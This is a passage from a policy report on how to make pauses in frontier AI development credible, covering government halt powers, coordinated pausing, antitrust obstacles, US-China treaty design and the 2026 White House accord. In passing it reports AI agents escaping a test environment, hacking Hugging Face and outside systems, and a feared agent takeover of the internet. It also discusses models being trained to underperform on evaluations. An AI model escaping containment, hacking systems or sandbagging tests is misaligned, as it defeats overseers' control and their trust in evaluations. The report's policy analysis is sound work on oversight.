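Conversely, a government that wants growth, or relies on a developer for military work, may not use its halt power when a model is dangerous. It would help if the law required the Secretary to either issue an order or publish reasons for refusing within, say, ten days of an evaluator's referral.

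### How a halt power supports a company's own promise

A halt power reduces what a developer can gain by cheating. Forfeiting a stake leaves the developer with the model it trained during the pause, whereas an order that arrives in time prevents it from finishing or selling that model. If h is the chance that the government stops the forbidden work before it pays off, and reputation counts for nothing, the stake has to satisfy

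F > (1 − h) × G ÷ (p × q)

This matters most where a financial stake alone isn't enough to deter a developer. In the earlier example, breaking a pause secured a lead worth $151 billion, so deterrence required a stake of $168 billion even with a 90% chance of detection and punishment. If the government also had a 90% chance of stopping the work in time, the required stake would fall to about $17 billion, roughly a seventh of what Anthropic's listing raised. The government can stop only work it knows about, so h, its chance of stopping the work in time, can't exceed the chance of detection.

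Developers can write pause contracts that make it easier for the government to order a halt. Such a contract could require the evaluator, on the day it reports that the trigger has occurred, to send the government its finding and the resumption condition the developer has already accepted. The Secretary would then have a written standard that the developer chose, which would make an order quicker to issue and harder to challenge as arbitrary. The developer could also agree in advance not to contest a short provisional order based on that finding.

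The developer would also have less to fear from rivals if they were subject to the same power, but it could not count on that under the June order.

A government power to order a halt won't make developers' promises credible if its use is unpredictable. A developer that expects a halt whenever it falls out with the White House gains little protection by keeping its promises, and has a reason to focus on staying in favour instead. Unpredictability may also discourage disclosure. Amazon reported a flaw in Fable 5, and within about a day the model was no longer available. Another company that finds a flaw in its own model could conclude that it should tell as few people as possible. A halt law should therefore treat prompt disclosure as a reason to give the developer time to fix the problem, when the danger allows it.

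## Turning one developer's finding into an industry-wide pause

The Commerce Department's June order took two of Anthropic's models off the market but left all its rivals' models on sale. A developer that keeps its promise to pause has the same problem, because its rivals carry on. Under an industry-wide trigger, a finding about one developer's model requires its rivals to pause too.

Such a rule has a technical rationale as well as a commercial one. Frontier developers train broadly similar models, so a dangerous ability that one developer finds in its own model may already exist in others, as Anthropic found with the exploit behind the June order.

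### How coordinated pausing would work

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside bodies test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
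5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would stop training (including fine-tuning) and releasing the failed model and similar ones. They would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model after releasing its weights, so participants would have to keep their frontier models closed.

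Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result has to be to trigger a pause, and which models count as "similar". The definition of "similar" could decide which developer wins the race. Suppose the leader's model fails a test and a rival is six months behind. If the rival's model doesn't count as similar, the rival can use the pause to catch up. If it does count, the rival has to pause because of an ability its own model may not have. One solution would be to bar every developer from training a larger model until its newest model has passed the same test, run by the same evaluator.

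The scheme comes in four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to enforce the pause. They could sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. They could all use one auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. Or a law could require both the tests and the pause.

Public pressure is the weakest of these options, for the same reasons that reputation is a weak penalty. The shared auditor is the best private option because the developer would not control the finding and the auditor could alert the other developers itself, provided each developer's contract gave it that right. METR already tests models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a suitable auditor may exist, but METR is not known to have permission to warn one company about another's results.

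### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

No developer wants to be the only one bound by a promise to pause. An assurance contract removes that risk by binding nobody until enough parties have signed. On Kickstarter, for example, backers pay only if a project reaches its funding target.

Suppose a one-quarter pause would cost each of four developers $3.4 billion, and each developer that stops reduces the danger by an amount worth $1.25 billion to every one of the four. A developer that stops alone loses $2.15 billion, so none will stop alone. If all four stop, each gains $5 billion in reduced danger and ends up $1.6 billion better off. The size of the benefit is an assumption, but for a company worth $1.5 trillion, $5 billion is the value of cutting the chance of losing everything by a third of a percentage point.

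If the contract needs all four signatures, signing can't leave any of these developers worse off. But a developer that expects a rival to refuse gets nothing either way, and may not bother to sign. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a solution, the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few others do. With a bonus of $50 million, signing is the better choice whatever the others do:

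| One developer's choice | The other three all sign | At least one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, no bonus | +$1.6 billion | 0 |
| Sign, with the bonus | +$1.6 billion | +$50 million |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

If all four sign, the sponsor pays nothing. If one refuses, the sponsor owes the other three $150 million in total.

The bonus works only on developers that value the pause at more than it costs them, so one sceptical company can block the pause. A company that put the whole benefit at $2 billion, for example, would lose $1.4 billion if the contract took effect, so it would sign only if it was almost certain that someone else would refuse.

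Requiring only three of the four signatures solves that problem but rewards the developer that doesn't sign. Each of the three that stopped would gain $350 million, while the fourth would gain $3.75 billion, plus any customers it took from them. Three developers should still sign in this example, because without the third signature nobody gains anything but the bonus. But each would rather be the one that stays out, so they could spend months waiting for one another to sign.

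These contracts only get developers to sign. They still need a trigger, monitoring and a penalty to keep a developer from cheating later.

### The endorsements of September 2026

The leading developers came closest to a joint commitment on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could cause catastrophic damage in a more capable system. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents behaving this way might be able to take over the entire internet.

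His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

He added that pacing does not mean halting training. He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". This is the idea behind coordinated pausing, but he did not propose a rule requiring it.

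Rivals responded to the essay within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening and added that the details still needed work, but none of the three said what would trigger a pause.

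David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown would look like a bid for regulation that favoured them. The challenge is fair when applied to bringing in evaluators and publishing test results, which each company can do by itself. It is less fair when applied to stopping, because a company that stops alone bears the full burden and gets only part of the benefit.

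Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei was asking the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Karpf argued that Amodei's proposals suited Anthropic and that the company could revise them when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's withdrawal of its 2023 pledge supports the last point. Karpf also argued that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them. He expected evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fifth as much to eventually apply for jobs there, which nothing in the September endorsements would prevent.

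Rivals have since taken some steps. Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and OpenAI postponed its stock market listing. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that six companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September. Late that month, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment. No rival is known to have stopped training because of either OpenAI pause.

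### Why an agreement to stop may be illegal

Six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

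The plaintiffs first have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Three executives praising a fourth's essay is fairly weak evidence of one, though courts can infer an agreement from conduct. A signed contract to coordinate pauses would prove that an agreement exists.

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including a bare agreement among competitors to produce less. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Executives who join a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

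An agreement to slow technology can also count as a restraint on competition. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would hold back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but a court would still ask whether rivals had agreed not to compete on product quality.

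A safety motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this ruling might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

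Courts give safety more weight when companies agree on a standard and then compete to meet it. They usually judge standards under the rule of reason, since a common test can help customers compare products, but they also look at who wrote the standard. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits to vote against approving plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court let a plastic conduit manufacturer's claim stand. A shared AI test would therefore be legally safer if independent scientists set the pass mark. Each developer should also decide for itself what to do when a model fails, but then rivals would have no obligation to pause, which would defeat the purpose of an industry-wide trigger.

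Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could pass on the warning and so avoid some antitrust problems. This would at least keep rivals from discussing their release plans with each other. A promise to stop might still violate antitrust law, because courts can treat matching contracts with one middleman as a single conspiracy. Apple lost such a case in 2015 over its contracts with five book publishers. The sponsor of an assurance contract would run the same risk.

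### Getting permission

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can share test methods under existing law but would take a large legal risk by agreeing on a date to stop training. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thought companies had more room for joint safety work than one would assume from the argument over a waiver.

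*An agency letter* is the easiest protection to get. Companies can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to sue, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a new exemption, and many favoured this kind of guidance. The agencies can be quick; in March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. But a letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

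A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. If officials find a possible direct threat to national defence, they can sponsor an agreement among competitors. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials must attend the meetings. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

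An AI agreement of this kind could name the trigger, the evaluator and the length of the pause, though nobody seems to have used the Act to get companies to produce less. The government could also end the agreement, so a developer should put its own penalties in a separate contract with an outside party.

*New legislation* could exempt a defined joint pause from antitrust law. A narrow exemption would cover only pauses that follow an independent finding, and would end when the pause does. It should not allow developers to discuss prices or customers. Congress could instead order every developer to stop when the finding is made, so that they would not need to agree among themselves.

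All of these routes depend on officials who have so far been hostile. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The administration later dismissed their request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

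Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint pause would freeze the leaders' positions and could protect them from newcomers. Anyone drafting an exemption should exclude companies well below the frontier from the pause, so they can keep competing until their models reach the leaders' level.

### Rules that would bind every developer

A law that applies to all developers avoids the antitrust problem and covers companies that would never have signed an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options for such a law and calls them tentative.

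A *full stop* would reserve 100% of compute for outside customers, as in the temporary pause described earlier. AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under one of the other options.

AI Futures Project proposes that developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Developers would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share for ordinary product research would be paying for work that benefited its rivals, so inspectors would not have to judge what counts as safety research. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and AI Futures Project assumed this would be equivalent to spending another 5% of compute on capabilities. The safety share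 would start at about 5% and rise once the arrangement seemed to work.

A rule could let developers use a model to help build new AI only if that model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it for research.

A cap on risk would require each company to keep its estimated chance of causing an existential catastrophe below a limit such as 1% a month. The estimate would be a weighted average of figures from several outside assessors with employee-level access. Unlike the other options, which reward a company only for being slower, this one rewards it for being safer.

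A 1% monthly risk adds up. If three companies each ran it for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. With five companies it would be 60%. AI Futures Project concedes that 1% is enormous by the standards of aviation, and chose it as a level the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. But a limit for each company allows more total risk every time another company reaches the frontier. It would be better to cap the industry's total risk and divide it among the companies.

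In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm.

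The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

A wait slows progress more when models are improving faster. If a developer produces a new model every 90 days and can make no progress while it waits, a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to 150–180 days and slow progress by 40–50%. If AI had shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress by 67–75%. The real effect would be smaller, because older models can keep working during the wait. With a new model every 90 days, the stricter nine-month rule would keep research about three generations behind, compared with one generation for a 90-day wait.

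| Rule | What sets it off | Who makes the finding | Developers that never agreed | How a company might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing by contract | A failed danger test | The developer or a shared auditor | Free to continue | Hide the result |
| Full stop | An official decision to pause | The government | Bound | Pass training off as customer work |
| 70% and 25% shares | No finding needed; the shares change with measured capability | Auditors | Bound | Make models underperform on tests |
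| Nine-month rule | No finding needed | Auditors check which model did the work | Bound | Use a newer model secretly |
| Risk cap | An estimate above the limit | Outside assessors | Bound | Withhold evidence of danger |
| 60–90 day wait | A newly trained frontier model | Evaluators could check the date | Bound | Deny that the model is new or at the frontier |

"Bound" here covers developers within the country that passes the law. Chinese developers would be outside all of these rules.

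The compute shares, the nine-month rule and the waiting period are easier to enforce than a danger test, because an auditor needs only records and dates. The government also can't easily use them against one company it dislikes. But they apply the same way however dangerous a model is. A developer that trained a very dangerous model could start using it on day 91, so a waiting period needs a separate trigger that can extend it. The pending FRONTIER Act would let officials halt work on a dangerous model, but they would apparently need a separate order for a rival's similar model.

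### Whether developers would hide bad results

If one failed test triggered an industry-wide pause, the pause could cost four developers a combined $13.6 billion a quarter. People at the company running the test would know this when deciding how thoroughly to test.

However, the trigger also reduces how much some developers lose by reporting a dangerous result. A leader that reports one and stops alone loses $3.4 billion for the quarter and perhaps its lead, which was valued at $151 billion in the earlier example. If everyone stops, it loses the $3.4 billion but keeps the lead. A company about to overtake the leader probably has the most reason to hide a bad result. A company that is falling behind may be tempted to raise a false alarm to stop everyone else.

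The shared auditor handles both problems best if it chooses the tests and runs them on every developer's models at the same time. No developer could then avoid a finding by not looking, and if a company reported an alarm about its own model, the others would have to pause only after the auditor confirmed it. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably also detect when a company has trained its models to underperform. To do this, the auditors would fine-tune the models on the tested task and use AI to review the company's research records.

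Developers will still learn some things before the auditor does. Cartel law encourages companies to report early. Daimler, for example, took part in the diesel agreement but paid no fine because it revealed the cartel to the Commission. A pause law could similarly exempt from fines the first developer to report a dangerous ability, and let it resume as soon as its own safeguards pass. A developer that knew of the ability and kept quiet would stay paused longer than its rivals.

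## Making a pause conditional on other countries

A US law can stop every developer in the United States but none in China, so a trigger that binds developers in both countries needs an agreement between their governments. A judge can fine a company or order it to stop, but nobody has that power over the United States or China. The International Court of Justice hears only countries that accept its jurisdiction, and it can't make a powerful country obey. A government will keep a promise to pause only while staying in the agreement looks better than leaving, so the terms have to make staying the better choice.

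### Treaty clauses that keep countries in

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can block it, as with an assurance contract that needs every signature. Thirty years later it is still not in force. The countries holding it up include the United States and China, which signed but never ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

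The more countries that must ratify, the less likely it is that all of them will. If each country had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would do so would be only 41% (0.98⁴⁴). With two countries, it would be 96%.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a better rule. It took effect only once 11 countries that together used two-thirds of those chemicals had joined. An AI treaty could base its threshold on computing power instead. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN panel's report that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A threshold of 86% of that computing power would therefore require both countries to join, but no others.

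While they waited for the nuclear test ban treaty to take effect, governments built about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Governments could likewise build and try out ways of checking data centres before an AI treaty takes effect.

*Suspension after a breach* lets a country stop complying with a treaty when another party cheats. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Russia denied it, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspector could settle the dispute. The United States suspended the treaty in 2019 and withdrew six months later. A five-year dispute would be too long for an AI treaty, which would need an agreed body to rule on a breach within weeks.

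The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 went further by making the punishment automatic. If a party formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed that this was lawful.

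This "snapback" worked only against Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran could do little except stop complying itself. An AI agreement between equals would need a penalty for each side. For example, the United States could ease its limits on chip sales and China could ease its limits on rare earth exports, with each country's limits returning automatically if the other cheated.

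The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with outsiders. Members stopped buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so staying out meant losing customers and supplies. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, helped by a fund that paid poorer countries' costs. Withholding advanced AI chips could put similar pressure on outsiders, but only if they want the chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is building its own industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

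Most arms treaties let members leave after giving notice. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006. A country that left an AI treaty could build what the treaty had prohibited much faster. On this report's earlier assumptions, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The notice period should therefore be long enough for the other members to respond, and inspectors should stay in the data centres until it ends. Chips that a country was able to buy because it was a member should stay under inspection even after it leaves.

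### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented the most detailed draft of such an agreement at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, and define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

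Their limits depend on how much computation a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |

Developers had already exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ operations with models such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴. The naval powers set a precedent for a limit below existing levels in 1922, when they agreed to scrap dozens of large warships. The small clusters that countries could keep outside monitored sites would take about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations.

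A technical body would run the inspections, keep a register of chips and monitor the larger permitted training runs. If a model showed worrying abilities, this body could order a pause to that run or a whole class of runs. It would answer to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Countries would have 120 days to move their large chip clusters into declared sites, and would need approval for every later transfer.

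In Scher and colleagues' draft, each member of the council can veto the technical body's decisions, which would apparently let a country block an order to pause its own training run. Reversing the vote, as the Iran deal did, would fix this, because a pause order would stand unless both countries agreed to lift it.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because a single improvement can make a limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. Monitored training runs could use only approved techniques, and any unfamiliar technique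 would be evidence of banned research. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

If a country exceeds the limits without approval, the others may assume, without proving intent, that it is trying to build superintelligence. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Such enforcement penalizes breaking the promise, but it also makes a mistaken accusation dangerous, particularly between nuclear powers.

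The condition for resuming is much less precise than the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest several possibilities but leave the details open. One is that a research field has had years of success at making AI systems do what people intend. They also acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement now, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building.

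### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have taken some early steps of that kind. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

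In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments announced this in almost the same words, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

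Bessent later said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing models before release. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could one day carry the warning that sets off a joint pause, but neither country has yet said it would stop anything if it received one.

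At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent reported one agreement, that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

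China sounds more willing to cooperate, but it could coordinate on safety without agreeing to pause. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had both rebuffed calls from the US tech industry to slow down. Chinese commentators expect American chip controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks, and predicts that they will focus on export controls and model governance. That could help a pause agreement, since those negotiators control what each side could offer, but they could also trade safety terms away for something else.

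Wider forums have produced even fewer binding commitments. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, was open to all 193 UN members, and a second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel deliberately made no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues also describe two rival groups forming. At a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. In Washington, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring growth.

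### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by AI Futures Project.

*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, stressed that the letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate pause. That made the letter easier to sign, and building the tools for slowing down is useful even to people who disagree about when to use them. But the letter didn't commit the signatories or their employers to anything. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi, wanted the US companies to agree among themselves first and left the question of China until afterwards.

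### How long the lead over China lasts

Many opponents of a domestic pause argue that it can last only as long as the American lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. By the first estimate, a three-month pause would use up half the American lead, and a one-year pause would leave China about six months ahead.

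AI Futures Project replies that slower US progress also slows China. Chinese companies rely partly on distillation from American models and could steal American methods or weights, so they would have less to copy if American models stopped improving.

The reply is right, but it helps less at the start of a pause, when Chinese developers would still have six months of American progress to copy. That progress may take less time to copy than it took to discover. Chinese developers would slow down once they drew level, because they would then depend on their own research and, on the UN panel's figures, about a fifth as much computing power. The slowdown would therefore limit any lead they gain more than it would stop them catching up. Better security at American companies would help earlier, by making existing models harder to steal.

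Whether losing the lead matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that China will use a powerful model against the United States, falling behind is a serious problem. If the worry is that a developer will lose control of its own model, an American lead does not prevent that from happening at an American company. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, argued that frontier research had become so dangerous that each company should stop even if the others continued, and that stopping would make it easier for the others to follow. thezvi did not yet agree, but was less sure than two weeks earlier.

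The lead argument is therefore a good reason to limit how long a country pauses alone, but a weak reason to refuse a pause of a few months. A government could also make the length of its pause depend on what China does. AI Futures Project suggests the United States could match Chinese restrictions and relax its own limits on risk if China accelerates.

### "We will pause if everyone does"

Saying "we will pause if everyone else does" is not a commitment on its own. Any government or company can say it, whether or not it means it, because "everyone" may never stop and nobody is responsible for checking. If every country says it and waits for the others, they can all keep their word and never pause. It can even do harm by giving each country an excuse to continue.

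A conditional promise can still bind. More than a dozen US states have passed laws to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have done the same. Each state has already passed its law, so it will not need to decide again when the condition is met, although it could still repeal the law first. To turn a conditional pause into a commitment of this kind, a government or developer would have to attach five things:

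1. *A list of who must stop.* It could name the United States and China, or cover every developer that has trained a model above a stated size.
2. *Someone else to decide whether they have stopped*, using a standard that inspectors can actually meet. A demand for complete certainty would let the promiser wait forever.
3. *A starting date*, such as 14 days after that finding.
4. *A duty that already exists.* A government could pass the pause law now and have it take effect on the finding. A developer could put the same condition in its charter and in the contract for its forfeitable stake.
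5. *A first step that does not wait for anyone.* The most useful would be to let foreign or neutral inspectors try out their checks in a working data centre, because without such checks nobody could establish that the others had stopped.

The terms should also cover what happens if a rival restarts. A right to resume immediately would protect the promiser, but one false alarm could then end the pause for everyone. A safer rule would require the same inspectors to confirm the restart, within perhaps two weeks, and would let the promiser resume only as far as its rival has.

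## Judging current pledges: the White House accord and Anthropic's waiting period

The United States and China are not close to agreeing on a pause, so for now outsiders mostly have to judge companies' domestic promises. Two recent ones still stand. Six companies signed the first at the White House on 29 September 2026, and Anthropic announced the second on 30 November.

Starting with the six items of a complete commitment saves time. If a pledge names nothing that must stop, a company can't break it by carrying on, and most of the five tests can't be applied to it.

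### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gets its name from President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to the others.

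Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
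3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

None of the four layers requires a company to stop training, using or releasing a model. The closest requirement is the duty to fix problems, which a company could meet by patching a model while training continues. The accord therefore doesn't specify what would trigger a pause or which activities would stop, so it can't specify when they could resume.

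The auditor decides only whether the controls work, and reports to the company's board. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objected that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, added that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their oversight. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, a clean report may be very weak evidence that the controls work.

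Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so the main penalty for breaking it is damage to a company's reputation. Existing law adds a little more deterrence. Investors might be able to sue a signatory that told them an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had, because that would be a false statement of fact. It would be much harder to punish a company that never appointed an auditor and said nothing about it.

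Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team can do its job without changing what the company does. An outside auditor and a board committee would help only if they heard such warnings and could make the executives act on them.

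Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description fits the text better. The accord could still be a useful start, because its last two layers would put in place people whom a pause commitment needs. Adding one term would bring it much closer to a pause commitment: if the auditor reports that the controls on a model have failed, the company stops training and releasing that model until the auditor reports that they work. That term would supply the trigger, the activity that stops, the outside decider and the condition for resuming. The companies would still need a rule for changing the terms and a remedy for breach.

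The best-documented step by a signatory since then is Anthropic's decision to let METR's embedded evaluators start work in October. Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators 17 days before the signing, so the accord didn't cause it. A simple way to check on the other signatories is to ask each one to name its outside auditor and the members of its board committee. A company that can't name them hasn't yet built the third and fourth layers.

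### What Anthropic promised in November

In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei announced two measures that concern what Anthropic does with its newest models.

The first is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an "experiment" and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

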